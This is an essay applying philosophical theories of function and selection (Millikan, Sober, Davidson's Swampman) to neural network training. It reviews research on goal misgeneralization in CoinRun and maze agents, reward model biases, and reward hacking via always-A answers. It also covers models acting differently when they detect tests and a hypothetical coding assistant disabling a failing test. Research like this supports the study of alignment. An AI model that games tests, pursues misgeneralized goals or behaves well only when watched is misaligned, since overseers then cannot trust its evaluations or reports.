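Choosing among checkpoints is selection in a fairly literal sense, even if gradient descent produced them all. The developer may release only one, which means rejecting the others. But this selection is weak, because picking one checkpoint out of eight provides no more information than three yes-or-no answers, which is far too little to build a complicated mechanism. It can only favour a disposition that some of the eight already have and others lack.

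Released models come closest to reproducing. If developers reuse a popular model's data and methods for its successor, or train the successor on the model's answers, the successor can inherit the model's traits. There have been few generations so far, and developers make many changes between them.

Some researchers apply selection to whole networks. Midler and Vazquez describe algorithms that test a population of networks, then produce the next generation by adding random noise to the weights of the best. This is selection in the ordinary sense. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) look instead at the algorithms researchers publish, which vary, inherit traits from earlier ones, and become more or less common over the years. They compare training a network to an organism's development, such as the growth of blood vessels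 towards tissue that needs oxygen. A process can therefore be development at one level and still involve selection among circuits at another.

### What depends on the answer

The constitutive claim depends heavily on whether training is selection or learning of the right kind. A theorist who requires copying will find little of it inside a single network. Millikan could still give the network's parts derived functions, because people designed the training software to reduce the loss and it does this by producing those parts. Garson finds the same argument about synapses needlessly roundabout. Garson's own theory seems to give functions to circuits that win a competition, but Garson presents it as a theory of biological functions, so extending it to software requires further argument. Dretske's and Shea's conditions on learning don't require competition, and gradient descent can meet those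 conditions more easily.

A weight can reach 0.1 because a worse copy was eliminated or because a gradient calculation moved it there. In both cases the weight is 0.1 because that value gives a lower loss than 0, so it would be strange if it had a function only in the first case. This favours the theories that accept learning from feedback as a source of functions, although someone who thinks that functions need actual past successes will see a real difference between the two cases.

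The evidential claim needs only a reliable causal link between what succeeds in training and what persists afterwards. Gradient descent provides one, and in the one-weight model it is more reliable than mutation, which depends on luck. The behavioural selection model can therefore be used to predict motives even if gradient descent isn't selection. But the predictions still depend on the update rule. The ordinary gradient strengthens rare actions very slowly, so anyone predicting whether the assistant will return a wrong value to pass a test needs to know how often it did so early in training.

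## What was selected for and what came along with it

Training strengthens whole patterns of behaviour, and a successful pattern has many properties that didn't contribute to its success. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy in the 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes the toy as containing balls of three sizes and a stack of discs with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When someone shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these happen to be the only green ones. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a small ball painted red would still reach the bottom.

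In biology, there is *selection of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than those that don't. There is *selection for* a trait only if having it causes them to do better. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping helps the animal, so there was selection for pumping and only selection of thumping. Traits can occur together because one gene affects both, or because the genes for them lie close together on a chromosome and offspring usually inherit both.

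### Spandrels

Some byproducts are unavoidable. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) describes St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Two arches that meet at a right angle leave a tapering triangular space between them, called a spandrel. Any dome set on four arches has spandrels, whether or not they are decorated, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold the mosaics.

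Gould and Lewontin complain that biologists often mistake a trait's present use for the reason it exists. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground, but its ancestors had longer ones, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

Gould and Lewontin also complain that biologists accept plausible stories without testing them. In one study, a researcher put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males were most aggressive the first time, and the researcher concluded that they had evolved to guard against rivals while their mates could still be unfaithful. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males might have recognised the dummy on later visits. Showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished between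 the two explanations.

### Fodor's argument

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini take Fodor's objection about flies and small, dark flying things much further. They argue that there can't be selection for one of two traits but not the other if the same organisms always have both. Applied to hearts, the argument that Sober attributes to them is:

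1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, then pumping would have spread without thumping if the two had come apart.
2. This could be true only if selection had a mind that preferred pumping, or if there were laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the rest of the organism and its surroundings.

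They conclude that there was no selection for pumping rather than thumping. They claim that there is no fact about which trait selection favoured, not just that we can't find out which it was.

Sober replies that biology does have suitable laws, though biologists usually call them models. Suppose a population has 300 males and 100 females, who together produce 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average two offspring each and females six. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, selection will favour parents who produce daughters. The result holds for any species that meets these conditions.

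Sober's main reply is that "selection for" a trait just means that the trait causes success, and scientists know how to tell causes from things that accompany them. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that we can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by serving each without the other. Similarly, biologists can disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both. These experiments show which trait causes success, but that fact doesn't depend on anyone doing them.

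Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object that whether a sieve sorts for large or small things depends on whether its user is panning for gold or sifting flour. Sober agrees, but says the sieve sorts by size, not colour, in either case. Survival and reproduction determine what counts as success in nature, as the reward does in reinforcement learning.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* notes that Fodor compared evolution with reinforcement learning and was sceptical about both. Researchers can test an artificial agent by separating two properties that always occurred together in its training and observing what it does.

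*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, and it learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

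The success rate alone could have hidden this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often on its way. The trained agent's success rate is therefore little evidence that it was looking for the coin. It may have done slightly better because it avoided lava and monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A different agent in the same situation went back for the coin, so the game didn't prevent going back.

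"Run to the end" is ambiguous too, because every training level ended at a wall on the far right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, so it was moving right, not heading for the wall. But the system also had a critic, which estimates future reward to guide the training of the part that acts. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The same training had led the two parts to track different things, and neither tracked the coin.

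### Whether Sober's reply works for goals

Sober's reply shows what the training rewarded. If the coin had been elsewhere, only agents that reached it would have scored, so there was selection for reaching the coin. But this doesn't show that the agent wants the coin. Each ball in Sober's toy has both a size and a colour, but an agent needn't have both a tendency to seek coins and a tendency to run right. This one seems to have had only the tendency to run right. Unlike the green paint, which had no effect on which balls were selected, running right earned the agent its rewards by taking it to the coin.

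We can learn what earns reward by moving the coin during training, and what the agent now steers towards by moving it afterwards. On the selected-effects theory, the function of the tendency to run right is still to get coins, so the agent fails when it runs past one.

Sometimes the training doesn't determine what it selected for either. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether training had selected for reaching yellow things or for reaching lines depends on how much reward each new object would have earned, which the original task doesn't specify. The researchers say only that the agent learned the wrong goal if it was meant to collect lines.

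### When a few levels distinguish the goals

Developers can make the training less ambiguous by including some levels in which the coin is elsewhere. Suppose they do this in 20 of 1,000 levels. An agent that always gets the coin earns an average of 10 points. If an agent that always runs right gets the coin in the other 980 levels and misses it in all 20, it earns:

(980 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 1,000 = 9.8

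The two goals therefore differ in reward in at most 2% of episodes. The true share is probably smaller, because an agent running right sometimes hits the coin by accident. If it does so in 55.5% of those episodes, it misses about nine coins in 1,000 levels and earns an average reward of 9.91.

The toy formula for competing motives shows why inductive bias matters so much here. Suppose the learner's inductive bias initially favours running right by ten to one, and rewards are measured as a share of the maximum. With a reward difference of 0.02, the two motives are equally favoured when e^(0.02k) = 10, so k must be about 115. If a tenth of the levels had the coin elsewhere, a k of 23 would be enough.

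In the actual experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. We can't tell from this result alone whether selection was strong enough to overcome a large initial bias or the bias was small.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the share of levels needed to separate two goals varies between tasks. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. The cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of training levels for the mouse to learn to seek it rather than the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough. A third game, about collecting keys to open chests, also needed about 10%. With a share between 1% and 10%, a developer could give both mice almost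 the same incentive to seek cheese and have only the second learn to do so.

They also prove that a wrong goal can survive if the levels that expose it are rare enough. For example, if such levels make up 2% of training, and training can stop anywhere within 2% of the best possible average reward, it can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, because it makes no assumptions about inductive bias. They propose repeatedly searching for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and training on those more often. This worked in the cheese example when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese outside the corner.

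The exceptions don't have to be spread evenly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers placed the coins throughout the rightmost fifth of each CoinRun level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

### How networks acquire byproducts

A byproduct disposition is a tendency that training produced even though the tendency didn't contribute to success in training. One source is a feature that merely accompanies success. Suppose the coding assistant's successful programs contain cheerful comments more often than its failed ones. If it gets a single reward for each whole attempt, the updates will make cheerful comments more likely, even though the tests don't check for them. This effect should average out over many attempts if the correlation is due to chance, but it won't if the correlation persists.

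Reward models, the networks that score answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, show how hard it can be to say what is a byproduct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from data used to train several of them. When only one answer in a pair was formatted as a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, 54.4%. Favoring lists or jargon therefore helps a reward model predict people's choices, so the preference isn't purely a byproduct. But the models took such preferences too far. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while leaving the rest much the same. On average, the strength of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

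Byproducts also arise because the same weights affect several behaviours. In the toy model of hot drinks, training on a sentence about coffee also changed the prediction for tea. The model had only one weight for all hot drinks, so neither prediction could change without the other, which makes the byproduct closely parallel to a spandrel. In large models, fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change behaviour on unrelated ones.

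Finally, a tendency can be left over from earlier training. If an early stage rewarded the coding assistant for apologising, the assistant may keep apologising when a later stage neither rewards nor penalises it. Because the habit contributed to success in the early stage, it is a byproduct only with respect to the later one.

### Retraining on altered data

Developers can test whether a property of the training data caused a behaviour by changing that property, training again from the same starting weights, and comparing the two models. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method in which researchers choose questions that reveal the behaviour, find the training documents that match those questions, edit the documents, and retrain.

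*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports a clean comparison of this kind, similar to CoinRun but with language models. The models were trained with reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems. In one version of the data, the right answer was always option A. In the other, the same options were shuffled. Every reward was for a correct answer, so a developer checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

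On new problems with shuffled answers, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time after training on the first version and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. After training on the shuffled version, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. The two versions differed only in the position of the answers, so the position must have caused the change. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, perhaps because they already got so many right that training did little to change them.

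The models could still do some mathematics after the training on option A. On a problem about how much more one juice box cost than another, a slightly larger model worked out that the difference was $2, which was option D, and then answered A.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. They sampled 50 answers for each order of the options. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

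| Training | Chose killing when it was option A | Chose killing when it was option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | 4% | 0% |
| Shuffled answers | 4% | 0% |
| Right answer always A | 84% | 0% |
| Right answer always A, then shuffled answers | 70% | 0% |

Swapping the options shows that the model was choosing a letter, although someone who saw only the 84% might conclude that training had given it violent values. The last row shows that this habit, a remnant of earlier training, largely survived 200 further training steps on shuffled problems. This is only one question put to one small model, but some other models also kept choosing A too often after the corrective training.

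### When removing the data changes little

Developers usually have to guess which training examples caused a behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied habits that Olmo models acquire in supervised fine-tuning, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They tried many methods of finding the responsible examples, removed the examples each method identified, and retrained. For most of the habits, no method did better than removing examples at random.

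This doesn't show that the removed examples had no effect. If thousands of examples each encourage bold type, half of them may be enough to teach it. Sober mentions the same difficulty for causal claims in general, since removing one of two causes that are each sufficient changes nothing. The methods may also have picked the wrong examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a useful check, retraining once without the examples ranked most influential and once without those ranked least influential. If the ranking is right, the trait should be weaker in the first model than in the second.

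Filtering training data can reduce unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an Olmo model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests after preference tuning. The researchers used probes to find the preference data responsible, and when they removed it and retrained the model, the behaviour became significantly less common.

Developers knew to look for compliance with harmful requests, but they can't design a test for a byproduct nobody has imagined. Ai2, which develops Olmo, reports that preference training also made a model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Researchers found this by analysing the preference data for likely effects, without having to define the behaviour first.

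### Removing a component

Researchers can also leave the data alone and intervene on the network. Disabling a component in a finished model shows what it does now, while blocking it during training shows what the model would have learned without it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, took the second approach with a small model that they fine-tuned on posts about personal finance from Reddit. They deliberately chose posts of which 70% leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. They proceeded as follows:

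1. They fine-tuned the model normally and found the strongest single pattern in the changes to each block of weights.
2. They discarded the fine-tuned weights but kept a record of the patterns.
3. They fine-tuned the original model again on the same posts, subtracting from each update the part that followed the pattern.

They then tested the models on political subjects unrelated to finance, such as gun control and immigration. The original model had a 0.336 probability of giving a right-leaning response. Normal fine-tuning raised this to 0.473, but fine-tuning with the pattern blocked raised it only to 0.397, so learning along that pattern accounted for a little over half of the shift. The model's financial advice also scored better with the pattern blocked than after normal fine-tuning, although both scores were well below the original model's.

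This method assumes that the unwanted tendency is the strongest pattern in the updates. If the task were simple enough, the strongest pattern might be the task itself, and blocking it would stop the model from learning what its developers wanted.

Sometimes a byproduct can't be separated from the intended ability this way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some biases in reward models, including a preference for answers that agree with the user, lie along the same direction in the network's activity as the reward signal. Removing that direction would also remove much of what makes the reward model useful.

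Developers can still try to separate the two in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled the worse one. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But the models still disagreed with people's choices on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%.

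## What selection history says about situations it never included

Developers can train against a byproduct once they have found it, but they often find it only when a model is in a situation that its training didn't include. In Millikan's theory, what a trait's selection history implies about such a situation depends on the trait's Normal conditions, which are the conditions we have to mention to explain how it performed its function on the occasions that led selection to favour it. The food in front of the toad's tongue was one such condition.

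*Explanation in Biopsychology* (Millikan, 2021) capitalises "Normal" as a reminder that these norms are ideals, not averages. A sperm cell's tail, for example, has the function of driving the cell into an egg. Nearly all sperm cells die without getting near one, so the conditions the tail needs are extremely unusual. They are still its Normal conditions, because sperm have tails today thanks to the few earlier sperm that met those conditions. Millikan also mentions a rumoured ability of babies to hibernate instantly when they fall into very cold water. Hardly any babies need this ability, but if it saved enough of them to spread the genes responsible, icy water is a Normal condition for it.

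Success doesn't prove that conditions are Normal. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan (2021) imagines honeybees that follow another bee's dance towards a spot with no nectar, until a strong wind blows them onto some flowers. The bees find nectar, but not in the way that explains why bees dance. Similarly, the CoinRun agent sometimes got the moved coin only because the coin was in its path as it went right.

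### What a function leaves open

A trait can keep its function when conditions change, but the explanation of how it performed that function applies only under Normal conditions, meaning those in which it historically performed the function. Under other conditions, what the trait does depends on how it is built, and mechanisms built differently can have the same record of success.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with magnetic north, which leads the bacteria down into mud where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria can follow it upwards and die. Bacteria that detected oxygen directly would have reached the mud just as reliably, and they would have ignored the bar magnet. Someone who knew only that selection favoured reaching the mud couldn't predict whether the bacteria would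 follow the bar magnet or ignore it.

Selection history may still determine whether the trip upwards is a failure. If the magnets' function is to take bacteria away from oxygen, they failed. But Dretske noticed that we could also describe their function as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly.

Millikan accepts that functions are poor predictors of what individuals do. She argues that a psychology based on functions isn't meant to predict this, partly because the environment often doesn't supply the conditions that functions depend on and partly because individuals are built differently. In her view, we mostly predict other people from their habits and the customs of their group. When friends lose each other in a crowd at a fair and have no habit to go on, they are bad at guessing where the others will go.

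Outside its Normal conditions, a mechanism may do one of three things:

- **Break down.** A diver passes out when the air tank is empty.
- **Repeat the old behaviour.** The bacteria follow the magnet as they would follow the earth's field.
- **Reach the old end by new means.** People with brain damage often find other ways to do what they did before.

### The agent that collected too many keys

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game with keys and chests, then tested it under different conditions. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and opening a chest uses up one key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio.

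The most chests the agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. With 3 keys and 6 chests, it can open 3, and it needs every key. With 6 keys and 3 chests, it can still open only 3, so half the keys are useless.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. A simplified calculation shows why training might not have discouraged this. Suppose each trip to a key or chest takes equally long, and a chest opened on the nth trip is worth 0.9ⁿ, because later rewards count for less. Then two strategies earn:

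| Strategy | 3 keys, 6 chests | 6 keys, 3 chests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch a key, open a chest, and repeat | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| The same, but leave the last chest until no keys remain | 2.00 | 1.85 |

In the training mazes the keys always ran out first, so the agent never reached the last chest and the two strategies were identical.

The agent still found its way around and opened chests, and it mostly repeated what had worked when keys were scarce. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures, leaving a chest unopened.

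During training, collecting keys earned reward only by letting the agent open chests. On the selected-effects theory, opening chests is therefore what collecting keys is for, and the trips to fetch surplus keys were failures. But the agent put off opening a chest it already had a key for in order to fetch a key it couldn't use, which it wouldn't have done if keys were purely a means. It still went on to open chests, so keys weren't its only end either. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

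The agent may instead have learned that keys are worth fetching without learning to check whether any chests are left, like the trained player that would keep taking the key after the door became worthless. Collecting keys would then be neither part of a plan to open chests nor quite a desire for keys. The agent's attempts to collect the pictures fit this explanation, because they suggest that anything resembling a key could attract it.

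### Counting only recent selection

Some theorists allow a function to change along with the conditions. On Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory (1994), a trait has the function of doing F only if selection favoured it for doing F in the recent past. Schwartz (1999) argues in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* that the earliest selection can give the wrong function, since feathers may have spread at first because they kept animals warm, and bones because they stored phosphates. The theory also explains why traits that have become useless, such as the emu's wings, no longer have their old function.

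If the developers removed the chests and started rewarding the agent for each key, then after enough training its key-collecting would no longer be for opening chests, and fetching every key would no longer be a mistake. But when the agent enters its first maze full of keys, all of its recent selection comes from mazes where keys were scarce, so the modern-history theory is no more help than Millikan's in predicting what it will do.

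Schwartz objects that a useful trait may not have undergone any recent selection for its useful effect. The trait may no longer vary, which leaves selection nothing to act on, or selection may preserve it for another reason. For example, researchers bred mice without a gene called *Syk* to learn what it does in the immune system. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene is also needed for growing blood vessels. Selection may therefore preserve *Syk* for its role in the embryo, even though it also matters to immunity.

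Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because methods such as GRPO stop changing the weights once every attempt at a task succeeds. On a strict modern-history theory, a skill could lose its function because the model had become completely reliable at it. Schwartz instead requires that the effect was selected for at some time, perhaps long ago, and that it has recently contributed to survival and reproduction. Paul Griffiths's version of the modern-history theory avoids part of the problem by also counting selection that would have happened if mutation had continued at the expected rate.

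### Training on more situations

Developers can also apply selection to more situations, as they did by moving the coin in some CoinRun levels. How much variety this takes depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed anywhere within a region in one corner of a maze, and varied the region's size between agents. The agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though location no longer told them exactly where the cheese was.

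Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests, and tested agents on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. They chose training mazes by searching for those where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score, which the search had to estimate. One version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. With so few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate could be much too low, and a maze where the agent wasted its time could look like one where it had done its best. One form of the search did worse than training on randomly chosen mazes. Given the true best score, it worked well even when very few of the original mazes had plentiful keys.

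In further experiments, the search prevented the wrong goal from developing even when none of the original levels would have exposed it, provided that the software could edit levels into ones that did. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent in such situations once they find them, and that the reward is correct there. The original difficulty also remains for any situations that the wider training doesn't include.

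### Whether general mechanisms keep their ends

Someone might reply that a sufficiently general mechanism will still serve its old purpose in new situations. A chameleon's skin, for example, matches patterns that no chameleon has met before. Millikan makes the same point with calluses, which protect a violinist's fingertips and a clarinettist's thumb, although selection never favoured anyone's ancestors for playing the clarinet. But the clarinet isn't really outside the mechanism's Normal conditions, which require only persistent rubbing.

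This explains well how old functions can cover new cases, but we can give the explanation only because we know that calluses form in response to rubbing. For the agent with the keys, "fetch what you need to open the remaining chests" and "fetch keys" both describe what worked in training. An agent with the first goal would treat a maze full of keys as another case of the old task, while an agent with the second would collect keys it doesn't need.

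A mechanism can also adapt its means to new situations and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid. A system that has memorised one sequence of moves gets stuck if it starts from a different square. Another system can find its way from any starting square, but always to the place where the goal used to be. From movements alone, the researchers calculated the probability that each system was heading for a destination. It was 0.07 for the system that got stuck and over 0.999 for the one that went to the wrong place, the same as for a system that found the goal wherever it was. They consider heading for the wrong destination potentially more dangerous than getting stuck, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

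### New powers

Suppose the coding assistant could only edit files and run programs on an isolated computer during training, and a company then gives it an account that controls the company's test server. It might issue commands that make no sense, ignore the account and go on editing files, or use the account to pursue whatever goal it already had. If its goal is to pass the tests, it could switch off a test that its code fails, whereas if its goal is to do what the user asked, it could find that the server is running an outdated test and tell the user.

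The assistant could not have used the account during training, so no update directly strengthened or weakened a tendency to misuse it. Training may have affected that tendency indirectly, for instance by penalising the assistant for deleting test files. But whether the assistant treats switching off a test as the same kind of act depends on what it learned from those penalties, and the record of rewards doesn't show what it learned.

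The obvious remedy is to give the assistant an imitation of the account during training. Training then selects for how the assistant would use the real account only if it treats the imitation the same way.

### Telling a test from real use

Many models can tell tests from real use to some extent. In a study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, leading models did this nearly as well as people, though they suspected tests too often. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, probes trained on one large model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reports that this ability grows with size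 across 15 models. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic saw one model's awareness of tests increase steadily during reinforcement learning.

Evidence suggests that models sometimes act differently when they notice a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages about being tested, and less often when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The edits didn't change its behaviour every time, possibly because the model had several goals or because it still suspected a test after the passages were removed.

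If a model behaves well partly because it thinks it may be in a test, that behaviour depends on a condition of its training, as the maze agent's behaviour depended on scarce keys. As long as someone is always grading, "behave well" and "behave well when someone may be grading" earn the same reward. A model that couldn't recognise real use would act the same way whichever of the two it had learned. A model that suspects tests too often will also carry some of its test behaviour into real use, but this protection is weakest when the signs of real use are hardest to fake in a test.

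The line between testing and deployment is becoming less clear, because developers monitor models in real use and build tests from real work. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* suggests that what matters to a model may be closer to whether an action could backfire, for example by leading to retraining, and how much the model would gain by getting away with it. Training can include episodes that look to the model like a chance to get away with something, but not a real chance, because the developers can score any episode and use it to change the weights.

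## Identical weights with different training histories

Training affects what a model later does only through the weights it produces. Two models with the same weights, run by the same program, will therefore respond the same way to any situation, including situations that were not in either model's training. If the constitutive claim is true, they could still have different goals, because they might have been trained differently.

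Philosophers know this problem from a 1987 thought experiment by Donald Davidson. He imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The strike destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which Davidson named Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts. He can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it. Davidson allowed that Swampman could come to have thoughts, but only after enough dealings with the world.

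Davidson objected that Swampman has no personal past. Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, adds that he has no evolutionary past either. Nothing in his head is there because earlier things like it helped anyone's ancestors. On her theory, his brain therefore has no function, he has no thoughts, and his apparent desires aren't for anything. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines a double that appears just as the original man has a heart attack. Both clutch their chests, but on the selected-effects theory only the man's heart is failing, because the double's heart isn't supposed to do anything. Organisational accounts avoid this result, since Swampman's heart helps keep him alive whatever its origin.

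Many people think the Swampman thought experiment refutes teleosemantics, the theory that content depends on functions acquired through selection or learning. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of some colleagues, whose main reason for not adopting the theory was Swampman.

### Water, a fuel gauge and the human species

Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O. People pick out water as the clear, tasteless liquid they can drink, and chemists found out which substance fits that description in our world. Someone dying of thirst in an imaginary desert would happily drink a different chemical that fitted it, but that doesn't count against the chemists' finding. Similarly, people pick out beliefs and desires by what they do, and according to teleosemantics, the states that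 do those things in the actual world are products of selection. An imaginary creature in which other states do them doesn't count against that claim.

Papineau used to say that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau now answers that it would clearly be wrong, because our moral concern depends on what a creature's states do rather than where they came from. He also allows that it might be correct to say that Swampman has beliefs, depending on how the word "belief" applies to imaginary cases.

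But the defence works only if Swampman is imaginary. Papineau admits that if many Swamppeople actually existed, they would show that selection isn't what beliefs and desires have in common. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore gives a similar argument that uses only actual organisms, and *Functions and mental representation* describes a method for producing a duplicate with no evolutionary history. Language models could also undermine the defence. If some of them turn out to have beliefs and desires, and gradient descent is neither selection nor learning of the right kind, they would be actual cases like Swampman.

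Other critics reject the comparison with water. Peter Schulte objects that being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas we can explain Swampman's behavior by his brain, without appealing to selection. Papineau has since replied that selection instead explains why the same cluster of features turns up in the representational systems of many different animals. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a single creature needs a history of selection to have those features.

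Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with a simpler object, a car that a whirlwind happens to assemble and that matches his own Toyota molecule for molecule. As *Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains, Dretske expects us to agree that the car's "fuel gauge" isn't for showing how much fuel is in the tank, and so doesn't represent it. If the needle never moved, we couldn't even say that the gauge was broken. A critic can accept this about the gauge and still point out that the pistons are turning the crankshaft. The gauge is also a poor analogy for a mind, because it needs a driver to read it, whereas Swampman uses his own states to find his way home.

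Millikan tries to show that the dispute is about more than the word "thought". A psychologist can test a few people and learn about the rest because people resemble one another as members of one species, with a shared history of copying and selection. Swampman resembles Davidson only because they have the same physical structure. We could learn a great deal about Davidson from Swampman, including Davidson's accent in French, but the resemblance doesn't make Swampman a member of the group that human psychology studies. Swampman is neither tall nor short, because there is no population to compare him with.

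Millikan also argues that present dispositions can't determine what Swampman is thinking about. Suppose we say he is thinking of a certain friend of Davidson's because he would recognise her. He would also "recognise" a double of hers if he met one, just as he might take a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland for a real one. To set these cases aside as abnormal, we would need a standard for which conditions are normal for him. Millikan argues that only a thinker's history can provide that standard, and Swampman has no history.

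This argument works well for friends and fairly well for rabbits, but less well for simple desires. If Swampman is standing in cold water and moving towards the bank, it's hard to believe that he has no desire to get out until he acquires the right kind of past.

### Copying and editing

More realistic versions of the problem arise whenever developers release a model, because they copy its weights onto many computers. If copies had no functions or goals, no released model would have any.

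Millikan's definition of proper function avoids this because it was designed to cover copies. The coding assistant's component for finding expected values is in the new file because it was in the old one, and it was in the old one because it led to reward. Swampman has no such link to Davidson. Any change to the original file would have carried over to the copy, but if Davidson had grown a beard the day before, Swampman would have had one only by another coincidence.

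A theory based on learning has to count the original's learning as the copy's. That seems reasonable, since the learning still explains why the copy acts as it does. But it is then harder to see why Butlin denies goals to a network that learned by imitating the player in the key game, because the player's learning also helps explain the imitator's choices.

Suppose an engineer writes new weights into the coding assistant by hand so that it warns users about suspicious tests. Papineau discusses a similar case, which David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson devised as an objection. A surgeon replaces a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant, which lets the patient form certain beliefs again. If a technician designed the implant, it has a selection history of a sort, through the technician's own beliefs and desires. Millikan's derived functions work similarly, and according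 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea also accepts functions that come from design. On Dretske's theory, the new weights would represent nothing until the model had learned to use them.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson then imagine that an identical implant forms in the laboratory overnight, by a fluke, and the surgeon uses that one by mistake. No patient would object to the difference. The difference can look even smaller in an edited model. If the engineer deletes a weight and restores it from a backup, the new number is a copy of the old one. If the engineer instead guesses the number correctly, it isn't a copy, although the file is the same in both cases.

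### Apples and snow

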